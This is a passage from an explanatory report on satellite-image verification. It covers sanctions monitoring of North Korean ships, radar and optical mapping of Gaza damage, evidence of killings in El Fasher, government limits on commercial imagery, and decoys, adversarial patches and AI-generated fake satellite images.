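Pictures of ship-to-ship transfers were important evidence, because a ship that would be recognised in a foreign port can still pass its cargo to one that would not. Reuters' *US Wants UN Sanctions on Seven Vessels Over North Korea Exports* (2025) reproduces a typical example, an August 2019 photograph of a floating crane moving coal from a North Korean ship near the Chinese port of Lianyungang. An unnamed UN member had given the photograph to the panel.

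The source of such pictures also made them easier to dismiss. When reporters asked China about the panel's photographs, it replied that they came from "a member state" and were "not the opinion of the expert group", as quoted in gCaptain's *Photos Capture North Korea Ships Sanctions Busting in Chinese Waters*. Commercial images are harder to dismiss this way because anyone can buy a copy and check it.

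In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended on 30 April. That October, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. By May 2026 it had published two reports, one on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and one on North Korean hacking and IT workers, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The report on military cooperation traced at least 64 voyages by four Russian cargo ships between the North Korean port of Rajin and Russia's Far East since September 2023. The report's estimate of the munitions delivered was 4.2 to 5.8 million, according to Lloyd's List.

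The team has less standing than the panel had. Some Security Council members appear to feel that it lacks the authority of a body with a UN mandate, and all the team's members are critics of North Korea. A British non-profit, the Open Source Centre, has taken over much of the public work on coal. In May 2025 it identified six ships that had carried North Korean coal and iron ore on at least 18 voyages, 17 of them to Chinese ports, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Moves to Designate Six Ships in UN Bid*. Some broadcast positions in Russian ports while loading in North Korea.

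These voyages were probably a small part of the trade. The Prada, one of the six under its old name Sophia, can carry at most 17,400 tonnes. A ship that size would need at least 86 trips to move the 1.5 million tons of coal that South Korean intelligence estimated for 2025 alone.

### After a ship has been identified

The Prada is the clearest case of satellite evidence being followed by enforcement. Satellite images showed it loading coal at the North Korean port of Nampo in September and December 2024, and the Open Source Centre published its findings the following May. South Korea has held the ship at the port of Pyeongtaek since March 2026 and confirmed in July that it had seized it for violating UN sanctions. Yonhap's *S. Korea seizes cargo vessel suspected of violating UN sanctions* (2026) reported that the authorities captured the ship and brought it to the port, while The Maritime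 Executive's *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea* (2026) reported that it docked there on 21 March for unknown reasons and officials then detained it. The seizure came about 18 months after the first images and was South Korea's first such action in more than two years.

The Cartier was in the same Open Source Centre report. In December 2025 the UN sanctions committee received a nomination to list it, the Prada and five other ships. All seven were still under consideration on 29 May 2026, according to the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations' *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026), in which ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service urged the committee to act. In August the committee had no chair because Security Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees. When the committee updated its list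 in November, it amended one entry and added no ships, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

The UN had added no ship to its sanctions list since 2018, largely because China and Russia objected, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet*. The panel had recommended adding 20 ships in 2023 alone, and better images would not have overcome the objections. North Korea has meanwhile replaced its old ships, and fewer than 10 of the 160 that observers recorded in 2024 were on the list, so a port official who checks arriving ships against it will let nearly all of them through.

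National governments and the EU can act without the Security Council, and in 2026 several used force against oil tankers. In February India boarded three tankers with links to Iran after analysing surveillance data, according to *Maritime Defense Weekly*, a bulletin from Windward, which sells ship tracking. On 1 December Spanish commandos from an EU naval force boarded the tanker Soufia 1 about 129 kilometres south of Oman. The EU had already sanctioned the ship. It had been sailing around the Arabian Sea for more than a month, and tracking data showed an unusual change in its movements, according to FleetLeaks' *European Force Boards Russian 'Shadow Fleet' Tanker Off Oman* (2026). The commandos found it empty and without a valid flag. The force then released it, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026). International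 law lets a warship board a ship to check its nationality, but that does not automatically give the navy a right to keep it.

Britain went further in June, when its forces intercepted the Smyrtos, a sanctioned tanker, in the English Channel. It was the first such operation led by Britain, according to Reuters' *British Forces Intercept Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). On 3 December, Schuler's *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (2026) reported that the ship was still anchored off the south coast of England with over 113,000 tonnes of oil on board.

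## Documenting war damage and mass killing

The satellite pictures that preceded the Prada's seizure came from a non-profit, not a government. Journalists and universities do the same kind of work in wars, where the relevant agreements are the laws of war, which prohibit attacks on civilians and the killing of prisoners. These investigators cannot demand access, but they publish their findings, so outsiders can check at least part of them.

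### Bomb craters in southern Gaza

Days after its war with Hamas began in October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to move south. That December, Stein, Willis and colleagues (2023) reported in the New York Times that Israel had routinely dropped 2,000-pound bombs, among its largest, in areas it had designated safe.

According to Business Insider (2023), the Times trained a program to recognise craters and ran it over satellite images of southern Gaza. It flagged more than 1,600 places. Jordan News describes how journalists reviewed every one to remove false alarms and looked for craters about 40 feet (12 metres) across, a size consistent with a 2,000-pound bomb. They concluded that Israel had dropped over 200 of these bombs in the area, according to Axios' *Over 50% of Gaza buildings damaged or destroyed in Israel's bombardment* (2024).

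That is about one in eight of the places flagged, but it is not the program's precision, because the program searched for craters in general and the journalists set aside correct alerts for smaller bombs' craters. Measuring the craters also requires sharp images. A 12-metre crater is 24 pixels wide at 50 cm resolution but only four pixels wide in a three-metre Planet image, where a one-pixel error changes the measured diameter by a quarter.

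Software saved less labour here than in the search for missile sites. The Gaza Strip covers about 365 square kilometres, so one analyst examining 100 square kilometres a day could search it in four days. During a war, though, searches must be repeated because people fill in craters and later strikes obscure them. Six weekly searches would take one person about three weeks of work.

The count is best read as a minimum. The journalists reviewed only what the program flagged, so they could remove false alarms but could not recover craters it missed. A bomb that brings down a building may also leave rubble instead of a visible crater. But the size rule may have included a few craters from smaller bombs, because a crater's width also depends on the soil and on how deep the bomb explodes.

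CNN worked with Synthetaic, the company that traced the Chinese balloon, to make a similar count with different software. Qiblawi, Goodwin and colleagues reported more than 500 craters over 12 metres wide from the first month of the war. Their count was not limited to the south, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Times figure.

The Times could compare the craters with Israel's statements about where civilians would be safe. The evacuation order worked much like a declaration under a treaty, and images show well whether a crater lies inside a declared area. They do not show what the bomb was meant to hit or how many civilians the commander expected to harm, and the legality of a strike depends on both. When the Times asked about the bombs, an Israeli military spokesperson said questions of this kind would be looked into "at a later stage".

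### Measuring damage with radar

Sellers of optical images were restricting pictures of Gaza by November 2023. Two geographers, Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, mapped the damage with free radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellite instead. Their work suggested that over half of the buildings in northern Gaza might have been damaged or destroyed by mid-November, and Scientific American reported that more than 120 news articles had cited it.

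The method measures how similar the radar echoes from two passes are, the same comparison that can reveal truck tracks on a closed road. Each echo's strength and phase together make one complex number. For a small patch of ground, the similarity of the two passes, called coherence, is:

coherence = |sum of (a × b*)| ÷ √(sum of |a|² × sum of |b|²)

Here *a* and *b* are the echoes from the same pixel on the two passes, and b* is *b* with its phase reversed. If the phase has shifted by the same amount across the patch, the terms add up and the result is 1. If the phases have changed at random, the terms largely cancel and the result is close to 0.

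Concrete buildings reflect radar in much the same way from one satellite pass to the next, so their coherence is high. Coherence drops when a building collapses, because the surfaces that reflected the waves have moved. But *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021), a paper on earthquake damage, points out that farming, plant growth and cars moving in a car park also lower coherence. The remedy is to learn how much each pixel's coherence normally varies and flag only unusual drops.

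Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025), in *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*, applied this to 61 wartime passes between October 2023 and October 2024:

1. They compared each wartime image with about two dozen images from before the war and averaged the coherence of each pixel.
2. They did the same with a pre-war image from about the same time of year, taken from nearly the same point in orbit. This gave each pixel a normal average and a normal spread.
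3. They flagged a pixel as damaged if its wartime average had dropped by more than a fixed amount and was also more than two standard deviations below normal.
4. They laid the flagged pixels over 330,079 building outlines, which volunteers had drawn from pre-war images, and counted a building as damaged if at least 99% of its outline was in flagged pixels.

For example, if a block's coherence normally averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a drop to 0.45 is five standard deviations and almost certainly reflects a real change on the ground. An orchard that normally averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10 could drop to 0.15 without raising an alert. About 14% of Gaza's buildings stood in areas where coherence was too low or too variable for the method to work, mostly places with few buildings.

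### Radar compared with the UN's analysts

Analysts at the UN's satellite centre assessed the same destruction by eye. They marked each damaged building in optical images with a resolution of 30 to 50 cm and graded it as destroyed, severely damaged, moderately damaged or possibly damaged. Scher and Van Den Hoek compared their own results with nine of the centre's surveys.

| Date of the UN's images | UN damage points found by radar, where the method works | UN damage points found by radar, all of Gaza |
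|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2023 | 56% | 45% |
| 26 November 2023 | 73% | 62% |
| 29 February 2024 | 88% | 77% |
| 6 September 2024 | 92% | 79% |

Across all nine surveys, the radar method detected 86.2% of the UN's damage points where the method works and 74.8% of all the UN's damage points. The paper's abstract says 92.5% of UN damage points were detected, but that figure is the average of the 86.2% and the 98.8% of the same points that the program correctly left unflagged in pre-war images.

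Recall rose over time partly because the comparison was cumulative, so a building missed on one pass could be detected on a later one. The method was therefore weakest in the first days of the war, when new information was scarcest.

The false-alarm rate of 1.2% also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from running the program on images from before the war, when any alert had to be wrong. Some of these alerts came from new roofs and solar panels. The test does not measure how often the program counts an intact building as damaged because a neighbouring one collapsed. This could happen often, since one pixel covers 1,600 square metres and the average building in Gaza covers 160.

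The totals were close in early September 2024, when the radar count was 175,691 buildings and the UN count was 163,778. By the end of October the radar count had reached 191,263, or 58% of all buildings. The two lists matched less closely on individual buildings. When Scher and Van Den Hoek merged the October radar list with the UN's, they got about 214,000 buildings, of which roughly 50,000 were only on the radar list and 23,000 only on the UN's. Some of the 50,000 were damaged after the UN count, because the radar list ran eight weeks longer.

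Neither list is a reliable standard for judging the other, because nobody had checked them on the ground. Analysts looking straight down can miss a building whose walls have failed under an intact roof, and in one earthquake zone where researchers checked on the ground, the UN's method had missed 26.8% of the damage. Radar, which views buildings from the side, can detect such damage. However, about a quarter of the UN's points in September 2024 were graded "possible" damage, which analysts could assign to a building because the buildings around it were destroyed. The UN centre does not publish its building outlines, so outsiders cannot determine building by building why the two lists differ. The UN's count had risen to 192,812 by July 2025, according to the satellite centre's publication on Gaza (UNOSAT, 2025).

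Radar's main advantage is speed, which could make it useful for monitoring ceasefires. It can produce a new map within hours of a satellite pass, while the UN centre took about a month to publish each survey. New damage averaged 2,300 buildings a day in the first six weeks of the war, and the rate was 78% lower during the truce of 24 to 30 November 2023.

The remaining 22%, about 500 buildings a day, does not show that anyone broke the truce. The satellite passed on 22 and 29 November, and fighting continued until the 24th. About 3,500 buildings were newly damaged that week, fewer than the 4,600 that two more days of fighting at the earlier rate would have damaged. A monitor would need passes close to the start and end of a truce to tell whether the damage came before or during it. Radar also does not show whether an air strike, a ground battle or a demolition crew destroyed a building. Barthelme,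 Scher and colleagues (2026), in *InSAR+*, have since combined the radar record with other data and tested training methods for cases where the exact date of the damage is unknown.

### Bodies and graves in El Fasher

Counting damaged buildings is much easier than finding evidence of killings. On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, took El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, after a siege of more than 500 days. The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University published its first report on the city's capture the next day.

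According to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025), images from 27 October showed objects the size and shape of bodies and reddish patches on the ground, none of which appeared in earlier images. An adult lying down is less than six pixels long at 30 cm, the best common commercial resolution, so nobody could recognise a body from the shape alone. The timing was stronger evidence, because bundles of clothing or dead animals can look similar but are less likely to appear in large numbers just as an armed group enters a city.

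The lab kept publishing as new images arrived, and its wording changed with the evidence:

| Report | What the images showed | How the finding was worded |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | New objects and reddish ground | "Consistent with" human bodies |
| Early November | Fresh pits and dark objects near a former children's hospital that the RSF used as a detention site | "Consistent with" bodies and mass graves |
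| 21 November | Signs of burning and burial near another hospital and in a residential area | "Possible" burnings and burials |
| December | At least 150 clusters of objects between 26 October and 28 November | "Consistent with" human remains, with a "high degree of confidence" that the RSF had carried out mass killings |

Geeska's *Satellite images show possible mass killings, body disposal by RSF* (2025) describes the pits, and allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025) describes the burnings. The December report judged a cluster by its size, when it appeared and whether there was reddish ground nearby, according to CounterVortex's *Sudan*.

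High confidence that a massacre took place comes from several separate observations taken together, since no single object in the images justifies it. For example, Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* reports that one cemetery gained around 90 burial mounds in the weeks before the city's takeover and none in the month after it. People would still have been dying, so the residents had either left, become too frightened to bury anyone, or died themselves while others disposed of the bodies.

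The lab's inference about survivors was weaker. Five days after the takeover, the lab suggested that most of the city's 260,000 civilians were still there, according to Middle East Eye (2025). Images can show a large crowd on a road but can easily miss small groups walking at night. One image from 30 October did show people gathering outside a village to the north-west.

The images also could not show who had killed the people on the ground, so that evidence came from witnesses and from the killers. Arab News' *New satellite images suggest ‘mass graves’ in Sudan’s El-Fasher* reported that the satellite findings matched eyewitness accounts and videos that RSF fighters had posted online. Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher* (2025) reported, based on several local eyewitnesses and the lab's findings, that the RSF was burying and burning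 bodies. This is good evidence that mass killing took place, but it does not give a death toll. A cluster may be one body or many, and the number of people in a grave cannot be counted from above.

The dated images were also a record that the RSF could not destroy. An investigator who reached the city months later could use them to decide where to dig, even if the bodies on the surface were gone.

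### Who can cut off the pictures

Yale's work used images from commercial sellers, including the American company Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Europe's Airbus. A verifier who depends on such companies also depends on the governments that regulate them or buy from them.

In March 2025, Ukraine's armed forces lost access to a US government portal that shares commercial satellite images bought by Washington. After President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the portal, suspended Ukraine's access "in accordance with the Administration's directive on support to Ukraine", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Maxar confirmed the suspension on 7 March and said its other customer programmes had not changed, according to Arab News. Industry sources said the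 US government had not stopped companies from photographing Ukraine. Ukraine's access was returning by 12 March, the day after talks between the two governments ended the pause, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

The 2026 limits on images of the Middle East went further, because they applied to paying customers. In the first days of the war with Iran, journalists used commercial images to report damage that the US government had not disclosed. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that CNN published a picture of a bombed operations centre in Kuwait, where six Americans had died, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that on 10 March Planet extended the delay on its images of the region to two weeks. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries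 from using the images to attack the United States and its allies.

On 4 April Planet went from delaying the images to withholding them indefinitely. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post (2026), the company said the US government had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily". The policy covered images taken since 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended. Vantor had imposed restrictions earlier and attributed them to its own policies. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises an article by the image analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, who point out that a request from Washington carries weight because the government is these companies' largest customer. By their account, the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

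In early July, Planet reopened about 250,000 of the withheld images. According to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), they show damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites. Access to images of the region was still only partly restored in November.

The EU also restricted free public images, delaying some Sentinel images of the Middle East by 24 hours. The delay followed an American diplomatic request of 26 May, according to the decision of 13 July by the Council of the EU (2026), and covers both radar and optical images. In October, Williams (2026) found in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* that Sentinel images of Gaza and parts of the West Bank also appeared to be delayed by 24 hours. AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) quotes the EU as saying that the measures protected European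 interests against possible threats.

The effect of such limits depends on what the verifier is looking for. A 24-hour delay makes little difference to a count of destroyed buildings or missile silos, which will still be there the next day. With a two-week delay, verifiers can no longer rely on low-resolution images to decide where to order high-resolution ones, because a truck or a pile of bodies may be gone by then. Indefinite withholding may leave a verifier with nothing to present during a dispute, even if the archive opens later.

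Buying images from several countries reduces the risk. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images of the Middle East, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. He questioned whether the restrictions worked, since an adversary could switch suppliers while journalists and aid organisations lost access. A verifier could switch too, but a government accused using a Chinese company's images would probably question their source, as China did with the UN panel's photographs.

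Arms control treaties have not dealt with this problem. The non-interference promises in the ABM Treaty and New START protected each side's own satellites, but did not stop governments from asking companies to withhold images from everyone else. An agreement that relied on commercial images would need a separate promise to keep them on sale, including during a crisis. American policy may be moving the other way. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs think the plan could give Washington more control over what those companies release.

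## Decoys, camouflage and faked satellite images

A government that cannot keep satellites away from its territory can still try to make their pictures misleading. This is called spoofing, which means deliberately giving an observer false evidence. On the ground, crews can set out dummy weapons or disguise real ones, so that an accurate photograph gives a false impression. Someone can also alter an image file or generate a fake one. Physical and digital spoofing need different defences, because a picture from a second satellite can expose a fire added by computer but not a dummy tank, which would appear in both pictures.

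### Dummy weapons in Kosovo and Ukraine

The Kosovo war of 1999 is a useful case because NATO sent investigators to the places its pilots had bombed. One pilot, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalled staying above 10,000 feet (about three kilometres) to avoid anti-aircraft fire and seeing more decoys as the war went on. Serbian troops mounted black logs on old lorry wheels, and these looked just like tanks from the air. According to The Independent, they also protected a bridge by building a fake one from polyethylene sheeting 300 metres away, which NATO "destroyed" many times.

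When the war ended, NATO put the number of tanks it had hit at 110. That July, 35 experts visited 429 places and examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, lists what they found:

| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck at the site | 26 |
| Hit supported by at least one source besides the aircrew | 67 |
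| Second report of the same hit | 19 |
| No way to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Known decoys therefore drew only about 6% of the 162 separate strikes. But the team could not establish what the pilots had hit in 60 cases, so the true share could be as high as 43%. NATO said Serbian crews had towed away the missing wrecks. Under a 1996 regional arms control agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, which suggests small losses. But Yugoslavia had also built the decoys, and its crews could have repaired damaged tanks, so the figures are not conclusive either.

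In Ukraine, both sides have used decoys on a much larger scale. In August 2022 a senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had spotted the copies and passed on their positions. The journalists saw photographs of the copies, but the missile count comes from the official. According to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*, at least half of the weapons of some types near the front are fake.

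Decoys are also cheap enough to outnumber the real weapons. Britain may send up to 30 decoys with every five real vehicles, and from about 25 metres away it is hard to tell which are real, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK sends "Ikea-style" mock-ups of weapons to Ukraine to fool Russians* (2025). Russia has imported at least $120 million worth of inflatable aircraft, helicopters and tanks from China since February 2022, partly to protect its airfields. That figure comes from trade records that The Telegraph obtained, as reported in 24 Канал's *120 миллионов на надувные самолеты и танки* (2026).

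Simple dummies are less useful against a treaty monitor than in a war, because a verifier can look at the same launcher again next week, while pilots and drone crews have minutes to decide whether a target is real.

### What decoys and hiding do to a count

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and puts out 300 decoys, and a detector flags 95% of the launchers and 80% of the decoys. It will flag 95 launchers and 240 decoys, so about 28% of its 335 alerts will be launchers.

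Hiding launchers lowers recall. If the state parks 60 of its 100 launchers in sheds and puts out no decoys, the detector finds 38 of the 40 that remain outside. Every alert is real, but recall drops to 38%. The table leaves out false alarms from ordinary objects such as trucks.

| What the state does | Alerts | Real launchers among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all 100 launchers in the open | 95 | 95 | 100% | 95% |
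| Adds 300 decoys | 335 | 95 | 28% | 95% |
| Hides 60 launchers | 38 | 38 | 100% | 38% |
| Does both | 278 | 38 | 14% | 38% |

At the British ratio of six decoys to one real vehicle, the same detector would have a precision of about 17%. Russian forces have used both methods together, putting visible dummy weapons near much better-concealed real ones, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*.

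Under a treaty that caps the number of launchers, hidden launchers are a bigger problem than decoys. An analyst with 38 correct alerts has no sign that another 62 launchers exist, and would likewise have no reason to count a disguised data center. Decoys, like dummy warheads, only raise the count, so a cheater seems to gain nothing from them.

The exception is a state that admits to having decoys. Suppose the cap is 100 launchers, and the state says 300 objects in the images are dummies. If 30 of them are real launchers, the state could have 130 and the images would look the same. Examining a random 20 of the 300 up close would find at least one real launcher about 89% of the time. A treaty that relied on satellites would therefore need to ban full-size dummies or give the other side a right to examine some of them.

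A decoy can also lower a count. In the plan for opening silo doors to satellites, Morić and Korda acknowledge that a host could put an inflatable or a cover inside a silo to make it look loaded or empty. Making a loaded silo look empty helps a state that is over its limit. They write that confidence in such a check would depend on how sharp the images and how sophisticated the decoys were.

Their proposal to paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers would work better against ordinary decoys, because an aircraft without a code would have to be either a dummy or an undeclared bomber, and its owner would have to explain which. They also expect the codes to discourage large-scale cheating.

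### Tyres on bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite images of Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, showed bombers with tyres on their wings. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. Crews also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, and an outline of a submarine appeared at a naval base.

According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), Russia put tyres on aircraft to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored pictures of a target. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the same explanation, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Her account is good evidence of why the tyres might work, but she gave no figures for how often they do.

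Analysts could still identify the aircraft in commercial images as Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers, and could see the tyres too. The trick works on software that acts alone, so it would not defeat a bomber count in which people check the images.

Retraining the software is also slow. Moore argued that if a new model takes six months to build, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted users to be able to label new images and retrain models themselves. A treaty monitor would need the same ability, because a state can change its camouflage faster than an agency can buy new software.

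### Patterns that make detectors miss objects

A subtler method is the adversarial patch, a pattern that a program has optimised to make a detector overlook an object or mistake it for something else. It usually looks to a person like a patch of odd colours.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) made patches designed to mislead an object detector and put them on or next to cars. The patches significantly reduced the detector's ability to find the cars in overhead images. The researchers also devised tests for the effects of lighting, weather and the distance between camera and target, and concluded that the threat to software for reading satellite images was "palpable".

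A year later, researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They put printed patches into desert scenes and tested them against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. Digital patches, added to the image on a computer, can fool this kind of detector, but the printed ones were "entirely ineffective". The researchers suggested that the real-world danger may be overstated.

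The difference between digital and printed patches probably explains much of the alarm about them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), which proposes a method for hiding aircraft, lists several earlier attacks on aerial detectors that had been tested only digitally. According to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), there is still relatively little research on how well physical patches perform in aerial images, or on whether a patch made for one detector also fools another.

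The effect probably fades with distance. A patch 1.5 metres wide on a car roof is five pixels wide in the sharpest common commercial images, which have 30 cm pixels, and less than one pixel wide in an image with three-metre pixels. Haze and low sun also change its colours. Its designer has to guess which detector the verifier uses, and the verifier can use two different detectors. A bomber with a 50-metre wingspan has much more room for a pattern, so patches could matter more for aircraft than for trucks.

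All four studies concern optical images. Radar does not record colour, so a printed pattern or an outline painted on tarmac should have little effect on a radar image. Decoys can be made to work against radar, though. The BBC describes some in Ukraine that imitate a tank's radar reflection.

A patch that worked would lower the detector's recall, just as hiding the object would. How much this matters depends on whether a person looks at the image anyway. An analyst checking a declared air base would see a bomber with a strange pattern on its wings and probably look more closely. In a search of a million tiles, nobody would see a tile that the detector had scored as empty.

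### Faked pictures

Faking the image requires no work at the site. Russia published faked satellite images about the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. In October 2026, *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) described a Russian military facility near St Petersburg that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps, a Russian map service, under copied squares of forest. The squares repeated, and other companies' images showed the buildings and paved areas underneath. A detector that searched only the Yandex images would have missed the facility.

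Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and his colleagues showed in 2021 that software could generate fake satellite images. They took the street layout of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, Washington, and had a neural network fill it in to look like satellite images of Seattle or Beijing. They also trained a program to tell the generated images from real ones by features such as colour and texture, and it was right most of the time. But a program trained on one generator's output may miss images from a newer one.

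By 2026 anyone could fake a satellite image. Fakes had spread during the war in Ukraine and the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, and many more spread during the war in Iran. In the best-known case, the Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the Iranian government, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. Chopra (2026) reported in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that the fake was an altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. The post had over 950,000 views by the end of March, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

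The table lists five of the fakes. The last column gives the latest date by which somebody had publicly exposed each one.

| Fake image | Who exposed it | What gave it away | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrecked radar in Qatar, posted on 3 March | Fact-checking site Lead Stories | One eight-sided antenna, where the real radar has three round ones | 3 March |
| The Tehran Times "before" and "after" | Several groups of fact-checkers | Cars in identical positions in the altered picture and the original | 9 March |
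| A strike on an aircraft painted on the ground in Iran | Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst | Meaningless coordinates and a hidden Google watermark | 9 March |
| The airport terminal in Niamey, Niger, on fire | The satellite company Vantor | Vantor's own images of the airport | 9 March |
| A burning refinery in Qatar | DW | Copies of the same smoke plume | 29 March |

The first of these comes from Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*. The account that posted the refinery picture impersonated MizarVision, a Chinese company that sells satellite analysis. MizarVision had announced in February that accounts using its name on X were impostors, so anyone who asked the company could have learned that the account was fake.

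These fakes were exposed quickly, some within a day, much faster than governments settle treaty disputes. But the list includes only fakes that somebody caught, mostly because of clumsy mistakes. It would not include a fake with correct coordinates, a plausible fire and no watermark.

An event may have happened even if an image of it is fake. Thompson could show that the picture of the radar in Qatar was false, but as of 3 March nobody outside Iran had confirmed or ruled out a strike on it. In the Bahrain case, Iran had attacked the base and genuine images from Planet and Airbus showed damage there, so a verifier who dismissed the claim because the picture was fake would have been wrong.

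Fact-checkers exposed most of these fakes by comparing them with a genuine image of the same place. Older Google Earth images were enough to show where a fake came from, but only a recent image can show a site's current state. Planet's two-week delay on images of the region left none readily available for comparison, according to Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East*, which cites The Economist.

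### A tool for making fakes, withdrawn after a day

On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place, type what they wanted to see and get a picture of it within seconds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Launches New Satellite Image AI Tool, Alarming Researchers* (2026) describes how the feature combined Google's satellite, aerial and 3D data with an image generator. Google suggested uses such as property plans and a view of Pompeii before the eruption.

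Within hours of Google releasing its AI satellite image feature, researchers had used it to make fake bomb craters, nuclear power plants and crowds of refugees. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Korda generated a Russian missile silo next to a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart. Google replied that every image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that its own tools can detect, and that it blocked harmful topics. Korda reports that researchers quickly disproved the watermark claim, and he doubts that people who come across such an image would bother to check. Google temporarily withdrew the feature on 31 July (Brumfiel, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026).

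Finding the watermark in a picture is strong evidence that someone used Google's software. Fact-checkers found it in the Tehran Times picture, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, and AFP found it in the picture of the painted aircraft. Its absence is no evidence that a picture is genuine, because other companies' generators do not add it.

The more serious effect on verification may be doubt about real images. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that AI-generated images let every side in a war replace documented facts with lasting doubt. In Korda's example, a government whose forces have bombed a school could publish a generated image of suspicious tunnels under the ruins. A state accused of building an undeclared site could do the same, or claim that the genuine image is fake.

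### Which defences work against which deception

Five defences come up repeatedly in this field, and none of them covers everything.

| Defence | Dummy weapons | Hidden or disguised weapons | Altered or invented images | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of sensor | Exposes painted outlines and simple inflatables | Radar defeats printed patterns, but not a roof | A faker has to invent a matching radar image | A second image of each place |
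| Several suppliers | No help | No help | Exposes changes made by one supplier or website | A second purchase |
| A long series of images | Exposes dummies that never move | May catch a weapon going in or out | Exposes objects with no history | Months of images |
| Signed images | No help | No help | Exposes any change after signing | Every supplier has to adopt it |
| Human review | Catches crude dummies | Catches tricks that fool only software | Catches repeated or impossible details | Analysts' time |

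A radar check could remove some of the decoys from the 335 alerts in the earlier example. If it keeps 95% of the real launchers and 30% of the decoys, because most of the decoys are rubber or wood, about 90 launchers and 72 decoys remain, and precision rises from 28% to 56%. If the decoys carry radar reflectors and 80% of them pass, 192 remain and precision is only 32%. These rates are invented, but they show that the value of radar depends on how much the state spends on its decoys. At $300 an image, a radar image for every alert would cost about $100,000, or less if some launchers were close enough together to share one.

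Comparing images from two suppliers is the simplest defence against altered files, and it exposed the fake forest on Yandex. Each supplier needs its own satellites, because two map websites may have bought the same photograph, and the suppliers should preferably be in different countries. This comparison does not detect physical decoys such as plywood launchers, because they appear in both suppliers' images.

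A long series of images helps expose decoys because crews regularly service real weapons, drive them out on exercises and leave tracks. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 would convince nobody without a "pattern of life". Morić and Korda expect verifiers to catch a cheater through inconsistencies that build up over time rather than through a single image. They argue that keeping up a deception would require ever more elaborate hidden infrastructure.

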